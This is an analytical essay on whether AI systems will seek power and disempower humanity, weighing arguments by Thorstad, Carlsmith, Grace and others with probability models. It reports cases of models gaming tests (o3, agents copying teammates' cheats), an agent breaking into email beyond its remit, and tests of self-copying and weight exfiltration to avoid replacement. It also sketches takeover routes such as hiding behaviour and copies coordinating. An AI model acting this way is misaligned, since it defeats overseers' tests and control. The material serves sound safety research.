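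Müller and Cannon reject the argument for another reason. They think its premises use "intelligence" in two senses. A system would need general intelligence like ours to escape human control, but they find the orthogonality thesis believable only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. AlphaGo has superhuman instrumental intelligence and threatens nobody, because it considers only the game. To become dangerous, it would have to realize that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They ask why a system that could realize this couldn't also realize that some things are more important than winning at Go. In their view, the broad thinking that would lead an AI system to seek power should also let it question its goal.

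The mathematician Olle Häggström disagrees, arguing in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent system could reflect on its final goal, but it would use that same goal as the standard for comparing it with others. A system whose final goal is to make paperclips, when considering whether to care about ecosystems instead, would choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips. That is usually its current goal, but there are exceptions, such as when a more powerful AI system promises it a huge number of paperclips if it switches and threatens to destroy paperclips if it doesn't.

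Häggström says much the same about ethics. A superintelligent Go program could consider whether killing all humans is bad, but if "bad" means winning fewer games, the program will conclude that it is not. He accepts that some of this is unsettled because there may be objective moral truths.

Häggström's reply works well for an agent that judges everything by one fixed goal, but it is less clear how it applies to other systems. It also brings instrumental convergence back into the argument. The system keeps its harmful goal because preserving a goal is one of the convergent subgoals, which Häggström says a sufficiently intelligent AI is likely to adopt "pretty much regardless of what its final goal is". So although Müller and Cannon state the argument without a premise about power, Häggström's defence of it relies on a fairly strong one. Müller and Cannon still accept that highly capable AI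 could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

*Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, by the research group AI Impacts, has three premises: some superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, the outcomes they prefer will probably be as bad as human extinction, and they will be able to bring those outcomes about or at least take control of the future from humans. None of these premises is about seeking power, but one reason given for the second is that most goals give a system an incentive to seek power, so even small differences from human goals can lead to intense conflict.

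Without that reason, the second premise loses much of its support. The premise is about the goals AI systems will probably have. A system with the goal of increasing a company's revenue, for example, is dangerous mainly because of what it might do to get more revenue. Some other goals, such as killing as many people as possible, are terrible in themselves, and a competent system with such a goal would be dangerous even without a general tendency to seek power.

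The table applies both versions of the test to each argument.

| Argument | Without any claim about power | If power is only said to be useful |
|---|---|---|
| Bales and colleagues | People might still give AI systems power or a desire for it. | This is their own wording, and it makes power-seeking plausible. |
| Bostrom | A dominant system might ignore people. | It has a motive to harm them and little to stop it. |
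| Dung | Capable systems might never try to take over. | They have a motive, but may have others that outweigh it. |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A system with strange wants might leave people alone. | Extinction is possible, but not nearly certain. |
| Ngo and colleagues | Systems might still learn to value resources for their own sake. | The argument survives if systems have long-term goals. |
| Christiano | AI systems cheat on their tasks. | Takeover depends on how far the cheating extends. |
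| Müller and Cannon | The argument is unchanged, and shows that disaster is possible. | Harmless final goals can now give a motive for harm. |
| AI Impacts | Only goals that are terrible in themselves lead to disaster. | More goals are dangerous, if systems pursue them hard enough. |

### How goal-directed a system has to be

The last entry depends on a matter of degree. AI Impacts writes, "Whether the argument goes through is a quantitative question, not an analytical one." Katja Grace, who works there, makes the case at length in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), which starts from an ideal agent that always does whatever best promotes its goals. Such agents easily come into conflict, even when their goals are compatible. An agent that wants everything to be red and one that wants everything to be a cube could both be satisfied with a world of red cubes, but if energy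 is scarce and each needs it for its own project, they become rivals.

No physical system can be an ideal agent of this kind, because the calculations are too difficult. Grace therefore imagines a range that starts with a thermostat. A thermostat that also opens and closes the windows is further along, and one that builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees is far beyond that. Humans are somewhere in between. Her "weak pseudo-agents" make some outcome much more likely without searching for new ways to achieve it or trying to become more consistent. One example is a robot that might tidy a house by following a huge number of rules about what to do in each position. Power, in the form of more money and computing, might help the robot keep the house tidy, but the robot wouldn't try to get it.

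Grace doubts that companies will always want something closer to the ideal agent. Employers often prefer people who predictably follow the rules to people who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways. AI Impacts gives the example of horses, which have goals of a sort but don't pursue them zealously. Horses are probably worth more to their owners for that reason.

Grace also questions whether self-improvement would reliably turn a weak agent into a strong one, as Omohundro expects. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. These preferences are circular. If the system notices the problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences are still circular. Grace thinks changes like this are probably rarer than real improvements, but she doesn't know.

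Even if there are real pressures toward stronger agents, we would need to know how strong those pressures are and how goal-directed a system must be to be dangerous. Grace also doubts that many AI systems will value the distant future enough to make taking over the world worthwhile.

Grace presents these as gaps in the argument that someone may be able to fill, not as proof that the risk is small. Some evidence since 2022 counts against her more reassuring possibilities. The Claude agent in Christiano's example looked for new ways to reach its objective when a person got in the way, which the tidying robot would never do. But its objective was a single challenge, so the example is better evidence of how resourceful AI agents have become than of how long-term their goals are.

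## The view that the argument needs a strong thesis

Grace questions how hard AI systems will push toward their goals. Thorstad, a philosopher, mentions a similar doubt but doesn't pursue it. He objects instead that an agent can have goals, pursue them competently and know that power would help, yet still be unwilling to ruin humanity to get it. He thinks Carlsmith's argument works only if a wide range of agents would be willing to do this, and that the leading arguments for this claim fail.

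### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad's case depends on keeping three claims apart:

- **Goal Realization.** Certain things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, and that this would be an existential catastrophe.

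Goal Realization applies to goals one at a time, but agents usually have several. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He admits to bending these scruples now and then, but says he wouldn't abandon them for a large sum. It would therefore be a mistake to predict that he would rob a bank just because money is useful to him.

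The same example shows how much the other two claims differ. Thorstad pursues money, in that he hopes to be paid every month, and so do most people, so Goal Pursuit is true of humans and money. Far fewer people rob banks, and almost nobody tries to gain permanent control of the world. Thorstad attributes this partly to the poor odds of success, but also to the fact that most people find world domination unappealing.

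Goal Pursuit could be true in a world where every AI system wanted somewhat more computing time and asked its owner for it, and no one lost control of anything. Disempowerment is the claim that power-seeking will reach the point where nearly all humans permanently lose power, so the argument needs a reason to expect power-seeking on that scale. Thorstad therefore holds that Disempowerment and Catastrophe need the third claim. This point applies mainly to Disempowerment, because Carlsmith's Catastrophe premise already assumes that humans have lost power and concerns only how bad that would be.

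Defenders of the argument have a reply to the bank example. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the If Anyone Builds It website that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, attributes the danger to indifference, not malice. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he cares about the people he would hurt, and a system that cared about nobody would not have that reason.

Thorstad could accept all of this. He says the argument has to show that AI systems would be "so utterly unconcerned with the consequences" that they would accept humanity's disempowerment as the price of power. So the disagreement is about whether AI systems will be indifferent, not about what indifferent ones would do. He overstates the requirement a little, because a system could care somewhat about people and still care more about something else.

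### How misaligned a system has to be

The usual reason to expect indifference is that AI systems will be misaligned. Thorstad reconstructs this as "the argument from misalignment", with two premises. The first, Misaligned Deployment, is that humanity will soon deploy a wide range of misaligned agents. The second, Misaligned Disempowerment, is that such agents would be likely to pursue things like power to a catastrophic degree. Together they are meant to yield Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

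A system can be misaligned in very minor ways. Thorstad imagines one that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. If that counts as misalignment, then Misaligned Deployment is almost certainly true, but Misaligned Disempowerment is implausible, because there is no reason to expect such a system to overthrow governments. The argument therefore needs evidence that developers will deploy systems whose misalignment is serious enough to make Misaligned Disempowerment plausible.

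Thorstad suggests two candidates. In catastrophic underweighting, an agent assigns much less disvalue to some types of human disempowerment than it should. In rapid swamping, an agent values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the disvalue of disempowering humanity.

To illustrate the difference with invented figures, suppose a takeover would let a system produce 10,000 extra cups of green tea, and that a well-aligned system would value each cup at 1 point and count human disempowerment as a loss of 1,000,000 points.

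| System | Value of a cup | Loss from disempowerment | Net value of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well aligned | 1 | 1,000,000 | −990,000 |
| Slightly too fond of tea | 1.1 | 1,000,000 | −989,000 |
| Catastrophic underweighting | 1 | 5,000 | +5,000 |
| Rapid swamping | 200 | 1,000,000 | +1,000,000 |

A system that gives too little weight to disempowerment doesn't always have a reason to take over. That depends on how the loss, as the system counts it, compares with what the system stands to gain. A system that counted disempowerment as a loss of 100,000 points, a tenth of the correct figure, would still have no reason to take over for 10,000 cups.

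This comparison can also work against Thorstad. If a takeover made two million extra cups possible, a system that valued each one at 1 point would come out a million points ahead. Its only flaw would be that its liking for tea never levels off. That looks like a small mistake as long as tea is scarce, and developers might not notice it in testing. So rapid swamping can occur even if a system's values don't look monstrous, provided that power would get the system enough of what it wants.

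### Thorstad's replies on training

Thorstad considers several reasons to think that training will produce misalignment this severe. One is reward mis-specification, in which developers reward something that only roughly matches what they want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines people asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it gives every living person tumors, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. Real cases are much less dramatic. In one, researchers rewarded an agent for seeing fewer tomatoes that needed water, and it learned to put a bucket over its head.

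Another reason is goal misgeneralization. In Carlsmith's mazes, a system may learn to look for green arrows instead of exits. An agent that learned to open chests with keys also learned the goal of collecting keys, and when researchers put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent, which learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, went on to cut down whole forests in other simulated environments.

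Thorstad replies that mis-specification would be very dangerous if developers had to write an AI system's goals as a simple formula, but that we can't just assume they will. Language models show a good understanding of morality and of what people mean. He cites the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argue that this makes such models much less likely to exploit a badly stated goal.

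He also tried Russell's example on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best. He asked it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumors, it answered that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives and not to cause unnecessary harm.

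Thorstad argues that misgeneralization becomes rarer and less severe as systems grow more capable and learn from a wider range of environments, much as it does in humans. A model that has learned from text on nearly every subject is unlikely to treat hoarding keys as the point of a game. GPT-4o rejected that strategy too. He adds that no known example comes close to the degree of misgeneralization that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires, and that many examples involve very simple systems.

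Thorstad also lists the worry that developers may fail to detect bad goals. AI systems are hard to interpret, and one with the goal of disempowering humanity would gain nothing by revealing it. He has no separate reply to this worry. He accepts that some mistakes will escape detection, but says that defenders still need to show that the mistakes will be extreme.

### GPT-4o's answers as evidence

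GPT-4o's answers are good evidence that it understands the request. Unlike Russell's imaginary system, it evidently doesn't take "as quickly as possible" to mean "whatever the consequences". Older arguments often relied on the assumption that people would have to spell out everything they cared about, and Thorstad is right that this assumption now looks doubtful.

But a model can understand what people want without being motivated to do it. Developers can mis-specify the scores they use in training even if the model understands every instruction. The model might then learn to get high scores in ways it can recognize as unwanted.

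This has happened on a small scale. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program. The program it wrote found the correct answer, which the scoring system had already calculated, and returned it instead of solving the problem. When the testers asked o3 ten times whether its plan matched what the user wanted, it answered "no" every time. On another task, telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference.

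METR considers the harm from such cheating relatively benign so far because the cheating is easy to notice. The example counts against Thorstad's inference from moral understanding to good behavior, but it isn't evidence of catastrophic underweighting, since cheating on a programming test is much closer to the green-tea end of the scale.

Another weakness of Thorstad's test is that it used a hypothetical situation. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) point out in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that a language model answering a question is in a very different position from an AI agent that uses the same model to act. They imagine a questionnaire in which a model is told that its developers will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is then asked whether it would. A real agent might learn of its replacement from one line in an email,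 among messages about lunch and a fire safety policy. Nobody would offer it a choice between two options, and it could act over many steps, most of which would look harmless.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which models that refused harmful requests in conversation often carried them out when working as agents. In another experiment, standard training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. They consider this evidence preliminary. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar "knowing-doing gap", in which a model can do well on a test about moral dilemmas and still behave destructively as an agent with conflicting goals.

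The most direct evidence comes from *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026). The study tested twelve models in nine evaluations, covering behavior such as cheating, lying under pressure and breaking rules. Each model was also given descriptions of the situations and asked to predict how often it would behave in these ways. The correlation between the models' predictions and their behavior was 0.04, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. Asking the models about AI agents in general worked somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.16.

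The models' predictions of harmful behavior were also about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic AI agent. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that we shouldn't be reassured when a model's answer is "I would not".

A correlation near zero means that models can't tell which situations will bring out their bad behavior, not that they behave badly most of the time. So this result mostly removes GPT-4o's answers as evidence of how an AI system would behave, but gives no reason to believe the opposite. Thorstad's own remark about detection has a similar effect. If a system with terrible goals would hide them, it would answer a question about tumors the same way a harmless system would. There is no reason to think GPT-4o was hiding anything, but asking a system wouldn't reveal terrible goals in the cases that matter most.

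Thorstad's other point, that the known examples of misgeneralization are minor, is harder to answer, though the examples have become a little more serious. Christiano described a Claude agent that broke into a programmer's email to complete a challenge. The agent was a capable language model rather than a simple program in a toy world, and its behavior was closer to robbing a bank than to hoarding keys. This example supports Goal Pursuit, including a willingness to harm people along the way, but not Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

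### Whether the danger is in the task

Some defenders try to avoid the question of what AI systems will care about by arguing that ambitious tasks are dangerous no matter who carries them out. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticizes this idea in the post *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. He uses "AI psychology" to mean anything that affects how an AI system works out what to do next, including its goals and planning habits.

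His main target is an argument by Rob Bensinger. Suppose we pick a plan at random from all possible plans that would achieve some enormously ambitious technological goal, such as running a fast copy of a human brain on a computer, with shorter plans more likely to be picked. Bensinger thinks that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone. If so, the danger would come from the task rather than from any particular feature of the AI system that performs it.

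Turner calls this "success-conditioned convergence" rather than instrumental convergence, because it is about the many plans that would achieve one difficult goal, not about agents with many different goals.

More importantly, neither claim predicts what an AI system will do unless we add an assumption about how it chooses. A system that cared only about success would follow the rule

chosen plan = the plan *p* with the highest SuccessProbability(*p*).

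A different system might first discard every dangerous plan and then choose the remaining plan most likely to succeed. Suppose the best dangerous plan has a 90% chance of success and the best safe plan has a 70% chance. The system that cares only about success picks the dangerous plan, while the other picks the safe plan and lowers its chance of success by 20 percentage points. Turner calls this difference the alignment tax. The size of the tax depends on the world, and systems differ in whether they will accept it.

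The one exception is a task that can't be done safely at all, where the danger comes from attempting it. At the other extreme, if safe plans work as well as dangerous ones, any danger comes from how the system chooses between them. Most tasks are presumably somewhere in between.

Even if dangerous plans vastly outnumber safe ones, it doesn't follow that an AI system will choose a dangerous one. Most ways for Thorstad, a philosopher, to get a million dollars by tomorrow are probably crimes, but that doesn't mean he will commit one. The idea that an AI system picks plans at random, with a preference for short ones, is itself an assumption about how it chooses, and not a very realistic one.

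A reader of the post replied with an analogy from physics. Imagine two equal containers of gas with a sliding door between them. Whoever closes the door will fail to trap more than 55% of the particles on one side, because very few arrangements of the particles are that uneven. This is a good explanation even though someone could in principle track the particles and move the door fast enough to sort them. Similarly, the number of dangerous plans might explain why real AI systems end up choosing them, even though a safer system is possible in principle.

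This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the mere possibility of a safe planner settles the matter. But nobody closing an ordinary door is trying to sort the particles, whereas AI developers are trying to steer their systems away from dangerous plans. The analogy holds only if their steering has very little effect. Turner himself allows that training a system hard for success might, by default, make it choose dangerous plans, partly because there are so many of them. Supporting that claim would require evidence about what training does to AI systems.

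Thorstad examines the arguments himself, including the mathematical theorems about power-seeking, and reaches much the same conclusion. He thinks many writers have tried to predict power-seeking while assuming very little about AI systems, and that they will have to say more about how these systems are built, what they can learn and how developers train them.

### Whether Carlsmith's argument needs this much

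Thorstad's Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is stronger than any of Carlsmith's premises. They concern only "some" deployed systems and power-seeking that scales "in aggregate", whereas Thorstad's claim is about what each of a wide range of agents would be likely to do.

Carlsmith's premises could be true even if Thorstad's claim is false. Suppose companies deploy 10,000 capable systems, of which 9,990 have scruples like Thorstad's and ten do not. If those ten manage to take over, Disempowerment is true even though hardly any of the systems wanted power on that scale. Or suppose that no system wants to rule the world, but thousands of them each refuse to give up some money, infrastructure or influence. People could end up with very little control, although no system was aiming for that.

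Thorstad could reply that Carlsmith does need a claim about a wide range of systems, because of the premise Alignment Difficulty. If only one in a thousand of the systems that developers could easily build would seek power, aligned systems wouldn't be much harder to build, and the premise would probably be false.

This is a good point, but it requires only a fairly mild claim, because even a little misaligned power-seeking during deployment is enough to fail Carlsmith's standard. Alignment Difficulty therefore requires a tendency that is widespread but may be weak. Disempowerment requires power-seeking with extreme results, but these could come from a few systems or from many acting on a small scale. Neither premise requires the tendency to be both widespread and extreme, as Catastrophic Goal Pursuit does.

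Tarsney's version of the argument requires only the even weaker premise that developers can't be very confident they have trained the tendency out. That could be true even if most of the systems they release turn out to be harmless.

Tarsney also describes Thorstad's arguments as primarily negative, meaning that they find a lack of support for convergent power-seeking but don't offer a general case against it. This matters because Carlsmith's argument is about probabilities. He doesn't claim to show that AI systems will seek power, and he gives Alignment Difficulty only a 40% chance. Someone could agree with Thorstad that the arguments for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit are inconclusive and still think 40% is about right. To show that the figure should be 4%, Thorstad would need positive evidence that AI systems will have scruples. His main evidence is that language models understand morality,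 which we have seen is a poor guide to how they act.

Thorstad thinks the burden of proof is on those who argue that the risk is real, because governments and donors have taken it so seriously that the case for it should be strong. That is a reasonable demand to make of Yudkowsky and Soares, who say that catastrophe is nearly certain. It is less reasonable to make of Carlsmith, who originally put the risk at about 5%. Carlsmith has to show that 5% is a sensible estimate, and he can do that without showing that most capable agents would try to disempower humanity.

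Even so, an important part of Thorstad's objection still holds. We can't infer from the usefulness of power how far any AI system will go to get it, even if we replace "a wide range" with "some". Anyone who gives Disempowerment a substantial probability needs a reason to expect catastrophic underweighting or rapid swamping in at least a few deployed systems, or else a reason to think that many smaller seizures of power would add up and that people couldn't reverse them.

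Carlsmith says more about whether people could correct the problem than about how far the systems would want to go in seeking power. He thinks training might produce a system that seeks power but won't harm people directly. Such a system would be misaligned by his definition, but it would have something like the scruples that keep Thorstad from robbing a bank.

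## The view that a modest tendency is enough

Even if Thorstad is right that most capable AI systems would have scruples about disempowering humanity, there are two reasons to worry. Companies may deploy so many systems that even a rare disposition to seek power appears in some of them. Disempowerment would also be so great a loss that even a small chance of it could justify a lot of effort to prevent it.

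These reasons support different conclusions, though people often confuse them. Having many AI systems can raise the probability that at least one seeks power. High stakes don't make that more likely, but they lower the probability at which it makes sense to act.

### The chance that at least one system seeks power

A company's decision to deploy one AI system may add very little to the total risk. Carlsmith points out that small risks can still build up over time and across many companies, much as small carbon emissions do.

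To see how fast they build up, suppose that each of N systems has a probability p of seeking power in a misaligned way at some point while it is in use. Suppose also that the systems are independent, so that learning what one of them does tells us nothing about the others. One system behaves well with probability 1 − p, and all N behave well with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one doesn't is therefore

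P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is one in a million and N is one million, this is about 63%. With 100,000 systems it is just under 10%, and with 10 million it is above 99.99%. Testing would probably miss a disposition this rare, because someone who watched 10,000 of these systems throughout their use would have a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

Real systems differ in how likely they are to seek power, and so do the situations that people put them in. If the first system has probability p₁, the second p₂ and so on, the formula becomes

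P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N).

If systems fail independently and their average chance of failure is fixed, differences in their individual chances make it more likely that at least one fails. In the extreme case, one system in the million is certain to seek power and the others never would. The average is still one in a million, but the chance of at least one failure is now 100%.

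The same thing happens when companies differ in how careful they are. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe a "winner's curse" in AI development, where the developers most likely to deploy a dangerous system are, other things being equal, those who most underestimate the danger. So the average developer's caution is a poor guide to how dangerous the riskiest deployed system will be.

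### Forecasting rare behavior from small tests

If failures are rare and depend on unusual situations, developers need a way to estimate them from tests much smaller than the deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose a method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They apply the formula with unequal probabilities to the queries people send to a language model, where one bad answer among billions could be enough to do harm.

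An ordinary safety test records whether the model misbehaved on each query. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the probability that it would, for instance by sampling many answers to the same query. Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the method takes the ten highest in the test and extrapolates from them. It first converts each probability p into a score,

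score = −log(−log p),

because the score of the worst query tends to rise by about the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the score rises by 1 with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, and that the worst of 100 queries has a score of −2, which corresponds to a probability of failure of about 0.06%. We should then expect the worst of 1,000 queries to have a probability of about 7%, and the worst of 10,000 about 37%. A developer who tried only the 100 queries, once each, would almost certainly see no failure.

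In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000. 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also found that the chance of at least one harmful answer could be high even when no single query was likely to produce one.

They then tried the method on power-seeking. They generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions for a 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude, casting it as an assistant in sales, medicine and other fields, with various personalities. The model answered two-option questions in which the misaligned option would increase its power, keep it running or move its weights (the learned numbers that determine how it responds) elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the misaligned option were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with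 12 for a simpler statistical method. Where no instructions in the test had made the model favor that option, the error was 14 points, compared with 18.

This is good evidence that a model's rare behaviors can be predictable, and that bad behavior absent from a small test may still appear in deployment. It is much weaker evidence about takeover. Like Thorstad's questions to GPT-4o, the two-option questions only show what a model answers, and Jones and colleagues warn that it might act differently in more open-ended situations. Their largest forecasts covered only a thousandfold increase in queries. The method also assumes that test queries resemble the ones the model will meet in use. If a system behaved well because it recognized a test, its probabilities in the test would not be a sound basis for predicting its behavior in use.

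### When the systems are copies

The 63% figure depends on a million deployed AI systems being independent of one another, which is unlikely. Many of them will be copies of one model with identical weights, so if training gave one copy a disposition to seek power, every copy will have it.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that this happened. In the other 95% of cases no copy has the disposition, and deploying more of them changes nothing. The chance that any copy seeks power is therefore at most 5%, whether there are ten copies or ten million. It could be lower, because a copy with the disposition might never meet a situation that triggers it. If each copy has a probability q of meeting one, independently of the rest, the chance is

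P(at least one) = 5% × [1 − (1 − q)^N],

which gets closer and closer to 5% as N grows but never passes it.

The table compares 100 copies that share a disposition in this way with 100 systems that each have a separate 5% chance of having it. For simplicity, any system with the disposition is assumed to act on it.

| | Separate 5% chances | One shared 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one system seeks power | 99.4% | 5% |
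| Average number that do | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that all 100 do | practically zero | 5% |

The average number of failures is the same in both columns. When the systems share a disposition, the failures are concentrated in a few possible futures, in which every system fails at once.

Uncertainty about p has a similar effect even when the systems aren't copies. Someone who gives a figure of one in a million probably isn't sure of it. They might think there is a 99% chance that training removes the tendency completely and a 1% chance that it leaves each system with a one in 10,000 probability of seeking power. The average is one in a million. But across a million systems, the chance of at least one failure is only about 1%, because there is a 99% chance that none of them has the tendency. So it is a mistake to put an average probability into the formula as if it were a known failure rate.

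Counting separately developed models makes more sense than counting copies. If ten companies each had an independent 5% chance of producing a model with the disposition, the chance that at least one did would be about 40%. Carlsmith similarly argues that if building safe systems takes real care, then the more companies and governments are building AI, the more likely it is that at least one falls short. He adds that their results could be correlated, for example if alignment turns out to be easy for everyone or hard for everyone.

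Some evidence suggests that models from different companies are less independent than they look. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment from before language models, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write separate versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. A later replication with programs written by AI agents also found many shared failures.

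More capable models may fail in more similar ways. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that, in simulated financial markets, the failures of two highly capable models from different companies were more closely correlated than those of two weaker models from the same company. These experiments concern mistakes rather than motives, so they don't show whether two companies' models would both seek power. But companies use similar data and training methods, which gives some reason to expect a problem with one model's goals to appear in others. In that case, models from ten companies would present fewer than ten independent chances of failure.

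### Misbehavior that spreads

Even systems that start out behaving well may not stay independent once they can see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether cheating spreads among AI agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the tests of their code was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions forbade them to work around the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

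Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's code and whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, Vaid planted the records and varied how many cheats they contained. Adding one accepted cheat to a record that had none raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in one OpenAI model and from 17% to 58% in another.

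Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the code of six neighbors, and made one agent in each network cheat in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

If power-seeking spread like this, a single failure could lead to many, so the chance of at least one failure would matter a good deal more. Catching the first failure might not be enough to stop the spread. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheats cheated anyway.

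Several facts count against applying the numbers to power-seeking. Cheating on a faulty programming test is a small violation, and a teammate's cheat may have spread partly because it showed agents how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass. Most of the experiments used copies of a single model, so they show how one model's weakness can spread through its copies. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

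In a smaller experiment, the habit did carry over. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The effect seems to depend heavily on what an agent can see at the time. That is somewhat reassuring, since people can control what goes into a shared record. Warnings from honest agents also kept cheating in the networks to 12% after three rounds, instead of 30%.

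### From some power-seeking to disempowerment

The formula gives the chance that at least one system seeks power, but both of Carlsmith's later premises require more than that. High-Impact Failures requires more than $1 trillion of combined damage. With a million independent systems, each with a one in a million probability of failure, the average number of failures is one, and the chance of three or more is about 8%. So the premise would usually be false unless one or two systems could do nearly all that damage. If each failure did $1 billion of damage, reaching $1 trillion would take about a thousand failures, and therefore about a billion deployed systems with the same probability of failure.

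Disempowerment is harder still, because a system that seeks power may not get it. Carlsmith says this step is "non-trivial", especially on a large scale. A system might have to hide what it is doing, compete for computing power, and get past the security of the time, which may itself rely on advanced AI. A lone rogue system would also face many systems that behave well.

We can add this to the calculation by letting s be the probability that an attempt succeeds. The chance that at least one of N independent systems both tries and succeeds is

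P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − ps)^N.

If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the 63% chance of some power-seeking becomes a 0.1% chance of a successful takeover. Raising the chance of a successful takeover to 63% would take a billion systems, and there would be about a thousand failed attempts on average for each success, which would give people a lot of warning.

Carlsmith gives reasons not to rely on such warnings. Developers might respond to an early failure by training systems not to do anything that people would detect, and the systems might learn to hide their bad behavior better. More capable systems should also be better at judging when an attempt would fail, so they would make fewer failed attempts. And some companies might carry on despite the warnings. If systems wait until they are likely to succeed, p may be lower but s will be much higher, and we can't estimate one from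 the other.

When every copy shares the disposition, the chance of any failure is at most 5%, so High-Impact Failures is less likely than the independent calculation might suggest. But a failure could involve systems throughout the economy at the same time, possibly including the ones that companies use to watch for trouble. Carlsmith thinks copies might coordinate and share information much better than groups of people do. If such a failure had a 20% chance of ending in disempowerment, the total risk would be 5% × 20%, or 1%. That is ten times the risk in the independent case when one attempt in a thousand succeeds, even though power-seeking of any kind is far less likely.

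The 20% is invented, and there are considerations on the other side. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that the number of copies is a poor measure of what they can do, because they may coordinate unreliably and share vulnerabilities. Shared failures could also expose many copies at once, and if one is caught stealing computing power, its developer has a reason to withdraw them all.

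A large number of AI systems can make it likely that at least one seeks power, but the argument needs the least support there. The more dangerous case is a widely used model whose copies would all seek a great deal of power, and how likely that is depends on what training does to the model. If those copies were willing to disempower humanity, they would have the kind of motivation that Thorstad doubts AI systems will have. One popular model could be enough for a catastrophe, but anyone who uses the 5% figure has to justify it by something other than the number of copies.

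### What high stakes change

A house doesn't become more likely to burn down when its owner fills it with valuable paintings, but the owner now has a better reason to buy a smoke alarm. The same is true of AI. The size of the loss is no evidence that AI systems will seek power. It affects how small a risk is worth paying to reduce. Roughly, a measure is worth taking if

reduction in risk × size of the loss > cost of the measure.

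The argument works even without counting all the people who might live in the future, whom some writers include to make the loss enormous. If a catastrophe would kill all of the roughly 340 million people in the United States, a measure that lowers its probability by 0.1 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.9%, saves 340,000 lives on average.

To compare that with the cost, economists use the value of a statistical life. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying by one in 10,000, then together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. At $10 million per life, the measure is worth

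340 million × 0.001 × $10 million = $3.4 trillion,

or $10,000 per person. It would be worth taking at any cost below that, although there is a 99.9% chance that it makes no difference.

Shulman and Thornley make a more careful version of this calculation for a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, so each American has at least a five in nine chance of dying in it. They assume a US population of 330 million and value each life at only $7 million, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range. On these assumptions, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth about $1.27 trillion.

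Shulman and Thornley then assume the government pays the full cost at the start and the whole benefit arrives ten years later. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above their cost estimate of $400 billion. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive. They think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, and with less cautious assumptions the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

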